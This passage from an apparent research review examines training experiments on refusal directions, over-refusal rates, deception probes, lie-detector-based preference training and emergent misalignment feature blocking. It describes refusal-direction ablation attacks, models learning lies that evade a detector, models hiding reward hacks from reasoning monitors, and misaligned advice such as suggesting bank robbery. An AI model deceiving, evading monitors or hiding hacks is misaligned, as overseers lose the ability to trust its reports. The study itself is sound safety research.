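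Training can make refusal depend less on the direction, even if the direction isn't removed during training. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on longer refusals that give reasons. Removing the refusal direction lowered the original models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points. The fine-tuned models' rates fell by at most 9.1 points, and they still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. Longer refusals may spread the relevant information over more directions. But none of these models stayed fully coherent after the removal, so it also damaged other abilities.

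The importance of a refusal direction therefore depends partly on the refusals in the training data. Arditi and colleagues found a dominant refusal direction in 13 chat models, but different training data might have produced chat models without one.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything would pass any test of whether refusal survives. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. They often use requests that merely sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

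In the DeepRefusal sweep, over-refusal rose from 20.0% at p = 0 to 49.5% at p = 1. The test had 200 requests, so the small increases up to p = 0.3 could be chance, but the later ones are too large for that. This may be because the direction normally helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Without it, the model may rely on cruder cues, such as alarming words.

Over-refusal is not an inevitable result of removing the direction, though. The table compares DeepRefusal at p = 0.5 with training on the same data without removal:

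| Model | Harmless requests refused, no removal | Harmless requests refused, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 28.5% | 30.5% |

Over-refusal fell sharply in two of the four models, and it was almost the same with ReFAT as in the matched run. Over-refusal can also be high without suppression. The three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Nguyen and colleagues trained to refuse rejected between 34.4% and 59.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% for the base model.

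The results depend heavily on the rest of the loss. Coalson and Hong added a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Without this term, their Gemma-2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. With this term at the highest weight they tried, it answered 94.5%, and the rate of harmful answers under adversarial prompts rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

Over-refusal can also make a model look independent of its refusal direction. Coalson and Hong evaluated a Llama-3-8B that had been trained on refusals with no direction removed. When they then removed its refusal direction, it gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time for the average-based direction and 16.0% for the optimised one, about as rarely as their own model. But in normal use it answered only 26% of harmless requests that sounded risky, compared with 92% for their model, so some of its apparent robustness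 may just be a tendency to refuse.

These over-refusal figures all come from models running normally, so they do not show whether a model can still tell harmless requests from harmful ones when the direction is removed. This matters most for Coalson and Hong's method, which removes directions on every harmful training request and never on harmless ones. A model could learn to treat the missing activation as a reason to refuse. It would then refuse harmful requests during the ablation test without recognising that they were harmful. This shortcut cannot explain why their models also resisted adversarial prompts when no direction was removed, but it could inflate the ablation results. Testing the models on harmless requests with the directions removed would show whether they had learned it. DeepRefusal largely avoids the problem by removing the direction on both kinds of request.

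### What the training experiments establish

The original refusal direction is replaceable when training rewards refusal. The clearest evidence is the DeepRefusal run at p = 1, where the direction was removed at every layer and token throughout fine-tuning and again during the test. Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests. High over-refusal weakens this result somewhat, but the run at p = 0.5 had much less over-refusal and a harmful-answer rate of 0.4%. For this model and this kind of fine-tuning, the model could learn another way to refuse without the direction that Arditi and colleagues would have found necessary in the finished model.

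ReFAT and DeepRefusal were designed to make models harder to misuse, not to test necessity, and neither study penalized the signature. Removing a direction in the forward pass does not stop the model from producing it when the removal is off. In Coalson and Hong's finished Llama-3-8B, the original direction was still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Like w₁ in the two-weight model, it remained even though the network had learned to work without it.

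No published study appears to have penalized a chat model's refusal direction in order to find out whether the model could still refuse. Several studies add a penalty that involves the direction, but they use it to preserve refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifts during ordinary fine-tuning and adds a loss term to hold it in place. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalizes changes within a set of refusal directions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the loss

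L = L_CE + γ (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} d_l²,

where L_CE is the ordinary loss on reasoning data, M is a set of layers and d_l is how far fine-tuning has shifted the activations along a safety direction. The penalty is zero when the activations have not moved. A suppression penalty would replace d_l with rᵀh, the activation along the direction itself, and would be zero only when the direction was inactive.

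Even if holding the direction in place preserves refusal, the direction may not be necessary for it. The penalty also limits other changes to the model, and the fine-tuning data may not train a replacement. A suppression test would need a matched control that penalizes a random direction. It would also have to recompute the refusal direction during training, since refusal might come to depend on a different one.

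Starting from a base model, before any chat training, would come closer to testing whether a model can learn to refuse without ever having had a refusal direction. But base models are not a completely clean starting point. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them.

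## Honesty: what happens when a sign of deception is penalized

The refusal experiments removed a direction that helps produce a wanted behaviour. Most training experiments on honesty instead penalize a sign of an unwanted behaviour, deception, in the hope of making the model honest. The interpretation of their results depends on whether the sign measures the model's representation of the truth, its intention to deceive or the falsehood of what it says.

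### Truth, intention and false answers

A truth direction separates a model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones. A deception direction separates activations during honest answers from activations during deceptive ones. Neither directly measures whether an answer is false. A model that has learned the wrong capital of Australia will give a false answer without deceiving anyone. It may also deceive a user without saying anything false, for example by mentioning only a product's good reviews when it has also read about a safety fault. Intention is the hardest part to measure, because researchers can only create conditions that make deception likely and then label the answers.

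Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B. Each system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user, while others only gave it a reason to. Luikham labelled the instructed cases according to the instruction, and labelled the rest by having another model judge the answers. The probes were logistic regressions, which turn a learned weighted sum of the activations into a probability of deception.

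Probes trained on spontaneous deception recognised instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy, while the best probes trained on instructed deception recognised spontaneous deception with 89.3% accuracy. When the probes also had to tell invented answers from omissions, those trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous inventions. A detector trained on instructed lies may therefore work poorly on spontaneous ones, which matter most in practice.

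### What a truth probe measures

A probe's training examples may not determine which of several things it reads. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either.

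Jayabahu scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means a perfect ranking in reverse. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for any probe

AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model then lied on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on average, which is also a very high score for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

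The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt. The result still shows that a low score from a truth probe is poor evidence that a model no longer represents the truth.

Retraining the probe can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. On rival trials, probes retrained for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000, whereas a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. The retrained probe was the misleading one here, whereas in the refusal experiments the fixed direction was misleading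 because the direction representing refusal had moved. A study of honesty therefore needs both kinds of probe, and its training examples should include cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

### Changing deception in finished models

Most interventions on deception directions in finished models steer the model and do not ablate the direction. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction v:

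h − αv.

Suppose activations average 2 along v during deceptive answers and −2 during honest ones. Ablation moves both groups to 0. Steering with α = 4 moves the deceptive group's average to −2, the same as the honest average. If the model then tells the truth, v can influence honesty, but the experiment doesn't show that deception depends on v.

Luikham steered at 14 layers. In scenarios where the model had spontaneously invented an answer, subtracting a direction derived from instructed deception made 96.6% of the answers honest, and subtracting one derived from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest. The sample was probably small, since these percentages would fit 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios. Random directions at the same strength made 35% honest on average, so interference unrelated to deception would have removed about a third of the inventions, far fewer than the deception directions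 did.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a search for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying in a model told to lie. Removing 12 of 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which the model makes things up by mistake. This is the right baseline because removing a mechanism for lying should leave ordinary errors in place. In the same study, steering raised the honesty rate from 20% to 60%, with little effect on other tasks.

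Other directions can be used to detect deception but not to control it. In *Rift* (2026), a deception direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Subtracting it in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not restore the truth in any of eight cases, and adding it did not produce coherent lies. This is a small sample from one small model, but Luikham's results point the same way. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53.0% accurate. Probes worked best on the tokens of the answer. Penalizing what the most accurate probe detects could therefore leave the computation that produces deception largely unchanged.

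### Dishonesty without a penalty on the probe

Before blaming a penalty for a change in a probe's reading, researchers need to know how the reading changes during training without the penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide an example of such training in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if a program could verify the supporting work. At some reward levels, the model learned to bluff by calling almost everything derivable.

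A linear probe trained before this training began, and kept fixed, still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones in ten models that had learned to bluff, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of underivable puzzles had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. An experimenter who looked only at these classifications would have concluded that the models now represented the false answer as true. The ranking shows that the models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally, but their answers no longer reflected the difference.

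Probes can also fail more completely even when training doesn't use them. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning never used the probe, yet the probe's average AUROC outside its own domain fell to 0.376 across four models. If a probe stops working on a penalized model, it might therefore have stopped working without the penalty too.

### Training against a lie detector

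*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on penalizing deception. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the system prompt for an app's assistant includes the fact that the app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. They count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation, so omissions don't count.

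They imagined two kinds of human labeller. Cheap ones prefer a lie if they do not notice it, and expensive ones always notice. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers check. It is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples. The resulting rewards were:

- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for a truthful answer
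- −1 for a lie that it caught

Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers to each question. They preferred a deceptive answer with reward R_d to a truthful one with reward R_t with probability

exp(R_d) / (exp(R_d) + exp(R_t)).

An undetected lie wins 73% of the time, while a detected one wins 12% by this formula, although the paper gives 5%. The detector's only role is to influence these labels, so it penalizes a sign of deception indirectly.

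Cundy and Gleave trained models on the labels in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, a second model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO can therefore lead the model to kinds of answer that are not in the dataset.

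### When the models became honest

The outcome depended on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it caught during labelling. Another model judged whether the final answers were deceptive. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B deceived in 22% of cases.

| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
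| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detection rate fell below a threshold, which different parts of the paper place between about 60% and 75%. Below that threshold, most models deceived more than 85% of the time. With DPO, deception increased gradually as detection got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

A short calculation shows why the dishonest GRPO models are so striking. If the detector catches a lie with probability t, the average reward for lying is

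2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average only if the detection rate, t, is below one third. At a detection rate of 57%, lies earn an average of 0.29, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would have earned more by telling the truth. The GRPO models must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed, and the detector used in their training missed nearly all of their lies.

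The third condition was how strongly training held the model to its starting point. GRPO maximised

R − β D_KL,

where R is the reward and D_KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. That model had learned from the preferred answers in the dataset and did not lie at a substantial rate. With about 70% of lies caught, deception fell towards zero as β increased. At β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. With about 90% caught, β mattered much less. A large β, like the penalties that anchor a refusal direction, preserves a behaviour that is already there without showing what the behaviour depends on.

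When Cundy and Gleave gave the scoring model better information by training it on the exact rewards instead of the simulated choices, GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce honest models. About 90% of answers were deceptive at a detection rate of 70%, and close to 25% were at a rate of 88%. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies, which would also raise the detection rate needed, but their comparison of models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend.

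### What changed in the dishonest models

Models can learn to change what a detector measures without becoming honest. In this experiment, however, the detector scores used for the labels and the main results come from the original model's activations as it processed the answers, not from the trained model's own. The trained model could lower these scores only by writing different answers, so the scores do not show whether its internal signs of deception weakened.

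The detector's score also changed only partly. Many lies from the model trained at 57% detection scored below the cutoff but well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in training.

In these runs, the detector's reading stayed low and deception survived, so a high reading is not necessary for deception. The honest runs are harder to interpret because they began with models that had already learned to be fairly honest, and lying was a poor strategy on average at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave used. The reward alone could have made the models honest, without any special connection between the detector and the way the model produces lies.

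Cundy and Gleave calculate that, at a detection rate of 80%, their method would need about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. If the labellers checked that many answers at random, a lie would earn 0.64 on average by their formula (the paper prints −0.29), still less than the truth. These random checks would catch fewer than half of the lies, compared with 80% for the detector. A training run that checked 80% of answers at random would be a useful matched control, because it would penalize as many lies without linking the penalty to a sign of deception.

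In a cheaper version of the method, the detector's result was final, so truthful answers that it flagged also earned −1. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In preliminary runs, deception fell as detection improved but rose again at detection rates of 90% to 100%. One model trained at 95% accounted for much of this rise, so it may be due to chance, but penalizing honest answers along with lies could plausibly have caused it.

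Whether training passes a gradient through the detector may also matter. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Fel and colleagues in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score became part of the training signal, provided that no gradient passed through the probe. No gradient passed through the detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment either. The standard suppression penalty, λ · S(θ), does pass a gradient through the measurement, so neither study shows whether a probe would stay reliable under it.

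### A parallel in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also serve as a sign of misbehaviour. Google analysed a small training run in which the training signal acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and measured how often the model took shortcuts without mentioning them. Such shortcuts, or reward hacks, earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

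| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts became rarer, while shortcuts seem to have become more common. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features did, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore overstates how many hacks went unmentioned, since the reasoning could mention a hack in fewer or different words.

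Google also had a nearly matched control, a run in which the training signal was no longer based on the reasoning. Words related to hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. It does not show that this pressure caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned which behaviour was rewarded.

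The parallel with lie detectors is only partial. A model's written reasoning is part of its output, and the model may use it to work out its answer, whereas the detector Cundy and Gleave used for labelling read a separate model. But in both cases the penalized sign became less informative about the behaviour researchers wanted to reduce.

### Suppressing a sign of honesty instead

All these penalties target deception. None of the experiments above tests whether honesty depends on a particular mechanism, which would require suppressing a sign of honesty during training and checking whether the model still answers truthfully.

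The two designs can differ by as little as a sign. Let v be a direction that points from honest activations to deceptive ones, with zero halfway between the two averages. A penalty on deception and a penalty on honesty could then be

S_deception = max(0, vᵀh)² and S_honesty = max(0, −vᵀh)².

The first is zero when the activation lies on the honest side and the second when it lies on the deceptive side. Deleting v in the forward pass would suppress both signs at once. A truth direction r needs a different penalty, because the model could use either end of it. One option is to penalize the gap between the average activations on true and false statements:

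S_truth = (rᵀ(μ_true − μ_false))².

The last two penalties test different claims. S_honesty asks whether truthful answers need an internal state typical of honest answering, and S_truth asks whether they need this particular representation of what is true. In both cases, the experimenter would want to know what the model still represents. A new probe, trained on examples in which the truth and the expected answer differ, could help:

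| Truthful answers after training | New probe can still read the truth | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Yes | Truthful answers do not need the suppressed sign, though another direction may do the same work |
| Survive | No | The model may encode the truth in a form that the probe cannot read |
| Lost | Yes | The model may still represent the truth but no longer report it, as in the bluffing experiment |
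| Lost | No | The model may have lost the knowledge, or the penalty may have damaged it more generally |

The second row matters because information often remains recoverable after researchers try to remove it. In the third row, the suppressed sign might have been part of the link between what the model represents and what it says. The training reward could also have favoured false answers, so the experiment would need an identical run without the penalty. It would also need a matched control to detect general damage.

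A drop in truthful answers could come from honest mistakes or from deception. To tell which, researchers could ask the same factual questions in settings where a lie would help the model and in settings where it would not. A model that had lost the knowledge should answer wrongly in both settings, while one that had learned to deceive should do so mainly where a lie would help it.

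## Emergent misalignment: blocked features and the return of the behaviour

A language model fine-tuned to give bad financial advice can start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to money, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified features that control this misalignment and penalized them during fine-tuning. When they trained for longer to test whether the misalignment would return, it came back.

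Emergent misalignment is an unsafe behaviour, but the test works as it would for a safe one. BLOCK-EM is the closest anyone has come to running the full test. The refusal experiments removed directions without penalizing them, and the lie detector in the honesty experiments was never shown to control deception. In BLOCK-EM, the features had passed a causal test before the penalty was applied, and training went on long enough for the model to develop a substitute.

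However, the training data directly reward only bad financial advice. They encourage harmful answers on other topics, which is the behaviour under study, only to the extent that a generally harmful disposition helps the model give that advice.

### From narrow training to broad harm

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the figure was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training requests included the explanation that the flawed code was for a security course.

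Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all their misaligned models. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

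### Choosing 20 features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu adapted this search to Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and compared it with the original at layer 20 of 32, where a sparse autoencoder supplied about 131,000 features. They used 44 general questions to select features in three steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation changed during fine-tuning, and kept the 250 largest rises and the 250 largest falls.
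2. They steered with each of these features. Pushing the original model the way fine-tuning had moved the feature should induce misalignment, and pushing the fine-tuned model the opposite way should repair it. They kept about 40 rising and 40 falling features that did this best.
3. For each remaining feature, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the features by their effect at that strength and kept the top 20.

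If M is the share of misaligned answers, a feature's score is

[M_original(steered) − M_original] + [M_tuned − M_tuned(steered)].

A feature that raises misalignment from 0% to 10% in the original model and lowers it from 40% to 26% in the fine-tuned one scores 24 points, the sum of the two changes. For their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected features that had both effects but ranked them only by how much they lowered misalignment in the fine-tuned model.

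As with steering for honesty, this screening shows that the features can influence misalignment, not that the fine-tuned model depends on them.

### A one-sided penalty

They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

L = L_task + λ E[Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)²].

Here z_k is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. K⁺ contains the selected features that rose during the first fine-tuning, and K⁻ contains those that fell. E is an average over the tokens of the training answers. A feature in K⁺ with an activation of 0.5 in the frozen copy adds 0.09 to the sum if its activation in the trained model rises to 0.8, and nothing if it drops to 0.3.

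The penalty therefore lets each feature stay as active as it originally was. The experiment tests whether emergent misalignment requires these features to move in the harmful direction, not whether it requires the features at all.

### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated the models on 29 new questions, averaging the verdicts of two judge models over three seeds. The original Llama gave no misaligned answers. After one epoch of fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the results were:

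| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

At the strongest setting, 12% of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this by freezing layers 21 to 32 and training only the layers up to the penalized one. With this change, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

The models still learned to give bad financial advice, so the penalty did not work simply by preventing learning. Penalising the same 20 features also worked with other training data. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% relative to training without the penalty. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A larger set of 42 features did better, although the paper's figures for it are inconsistent.

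### Did the choice of features matter?

Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. This control is weaker than it looks, because a one-sided penalty has no effect unless a feature moves in the penalized direction. Most random features probably moved little during fine-tuning, so the penalty would hardly have interfered with training. A matched control would need features that move about as much as the selected ones.

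In another comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the 20 features that had changed most during the first fine-tuning, without testing whether they affected behaviour. These features were certain to trigger the penalty, but blocking them only partly reduced misalignment. Causal screening therefore seems to have provided information beyond the size of each feature's change.

They also kept the 20 selected features but shuffled which ones counted as rising and which as falling. The penalty then worked much less well. It should still reduce misalignment somewhat, since a random shuffle leaves some features with the correct sign. The result shows that the direction of the constraint matters and that penalizing these features is not enough by itself.

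Blocking only the rising features or only the falling ones also worked less well than blocking both. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked features from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three features added just before the drop had little effect when blocked alone, so the drop seems to depend on blocking enough features together. One would expect this if several features can have similar effects.

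### The misalignment returns

Misalignment gradually returned with more epochs on the same data, even under strong penalties. A model trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. At the stated batch size of 64, two epochs are about 184 training steps, so training got around the penalty quickly.

The longer runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas the one-epoch runs reduced it steadily to zero. The 32% is therefore not strictly a later point on the same curve as the one-epoch results, although the average learning rate per epoch was about the same.

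The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout the longer training. If the 20 features stayed blocked, the return of the behaviour refutes the claim that emergent misalignment can develop only by strengthening or weakening them. An experimenter who stopped after one epoch would have had good reason to believe that claim, because the features had passed a causal test, blocking them had nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the model could still do the trained task.

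A near-zero penalty shows only that the features stayed suppressed on the training answers, which were all about finance. As in Şahin and colleagues' failed penalty on random sequences, the suppression may have held only where the penalty applied, and the features could have become active again on the general questions used to measure misalignment. Measuring the original 20 features on those questions in the two-epoch model would show whether they did, but the paper does not report this.

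### Where the new route runs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for the behaviour's return: the features may have changed meaning, the model may have used other features at layer 20, or the later layers may have bypassed the block.

The sparse autoencoder was trained before the fine-tuning and then frozen. If the model's internal representations shifted during fine-tuning (feature drift), a feature that once promoted misalignment might come to represent something else, and penalizing it would no longer help. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked for this by measuring how well the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations at layer 20. Reconstruction quality stayed high throughout, which makes a wholesale change unlikely, but an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if a few features have changed their effect on behaviour. Repeating the steering tests on the original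 20 features in the two-epoch model would test this more directly.

**Bypass in later layers.** Misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so the return does not require changes in those layers. Such changes might still contribute when those layers are trained. The penalty at layer 20 does not directly affect their weights, so they could learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20.

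The remaining possibility is that the earlier layers learned to send a similar signal through directions at layer 20 that the 20 blocked features do not cover. Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour this explanation, partly because of two experiments with activation patching, which runs one model while replacing some of its activations with those of another.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the two-epoch model's activations on the question with the original model's, one layer at a time, and then let it answer normally. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. In the other experiment, they replaced the activation at layer 20 for every token of the answer. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

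The later layers therefore cannot produce the misalignment without changes that fine-tuning made at or before layer 20. But the patch replaces the whole activation, so it removes every change that has reached that point. It cannot show which directions carry the signal, or whether the original 20 features are among them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the directions by repeating their search on the two-epoch model. The 20 best features scored 14 points on average, compared with 24 for the original set. Part of this gap may arise because the two-epoch model was less misaligned to begin with, so steering had less to repair. The search used general questions, so it would probably have found the original features if they had risen strongly again. They describe the set they found as new but do not say how far the two sets overlap.

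Finally, they repeated the long training runs with features from both searches blocked. Misalignment was lower than with the original set at every epoch and penalty strength they compared. This fits the idea that the new features were responsible for some of the returning behaviour, but the enlarged set had 100 features and the original had 20. Blocking more features also generally reduced misalignment in the one-epoch runs, so the difference may be due to the size of the set. A fairer comparison would block 100 features drawn only from the original search.

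The evidence favours a new route through layer 20 over either alternative, but it does not show whether training built that route or strengthened one that already existed. The search scores could help answer this, because half of each feature's score measures how much misalignment the feature can induce in the original model. If the new features score well on that half, the original model already had the means to use them.

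### Removing a direction or supplying it

Two earlier methods also change a direction during fine-tuning, one by subtracting it and the other by adding it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training and restores them for the test. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

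Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a fixed multiple of an unwanted persona vector throughout training. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) computes one for "evil" as the difference between average activations on answers written under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one.

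It may seem odd that adding an evil direction prevents misalignment. A simplified example shows why it can. Suppose the activation along e starts at 1, and the model fits the bad advice best when the rest of the network receives a value of 3. Each intervention leaves a different value once it is switched off:

| During training | What the network receives | Value after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
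| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Add 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | About 1, since nothing trains it |
| Strong penalty on any rise above 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

Adding, removing and penalizing all leave the value near 1, but they affect training differently. Adding 2 gives the network what it needs to fit the data, so there is little pressure to change anything else. Removing or penalizing the direction leaves the data poorly fitted, so training keeps pushing the network towards some other solution.

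Preventative steering therefore provides little evidence about whether misalignment depends on the direction. Its success suggests that the training data normally push the model along that direction, but the method removes that pressure instead of testing what the model would do without the direction. Concept ablation is closer to a necessity test. Its success shows that the models could learn to write insecure code without the chosen directions, and that most of the broad misalignment did not arise in another way during the training they received. BLOCK-EM's longer runs suggest that this might not last with more training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also notes that concept ablation has been validated on only two models, and proposes stopping training early as a simpler defence.

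Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering and found that it prevented emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning while keeping answers coherent. But it also hindered the narrow bad behaviour that the data were meant to teach, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. The example above suggests that the narrow behaviour may suffer because the added vector supplies part of it during training, and the model loses that part when the vector is removed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM gave a better balance between reducing misalignment and preserving the trained task than preventative steering, steering after training and two other defences.

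### When pushing away from the direction backfires

The example also predicts that subtracting the direction during training should make misalignment worse afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt observed this when they trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | No steering | Steered away from misalignment | Steered along random directions |
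|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The random directions had the same length, so interference in general does not explain the increase. Drake and Eberstadt think the model compensated by moving further along the misaligned direction.

Their other experiment, which used insecure code, had the opposite result. They deleted a single misalignment direction from the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B during training and restored it for the test. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The gap appeared in all three seeds. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, nearly as often as the control (10.4%).

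Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the training data. They say a model learning insecure code uses the misaligned direction as a shortcut it can do without, whereas a model learning bad medical advice uses it as part of the solution. But one experiment removed the direction while the other subtracted a fixed amount of it, and the two also used different fine-tuning methods. The arithmetic of subtraction could explain much of the contrast even if the datasets made no difference. Removing the direction during training on bad medical advice would help separate these explanations.

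### The same subspace before and after training

Nadaf's study comes closer to that experiment, and also compares removal during training with removal from a finished model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf then used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions, or subspace.

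| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Subspace removed throughout training on bad advice | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed from the finished misaligned model | Fell by 36% in relative terms |
| Random subspace removed from the finished model | Almost no change |

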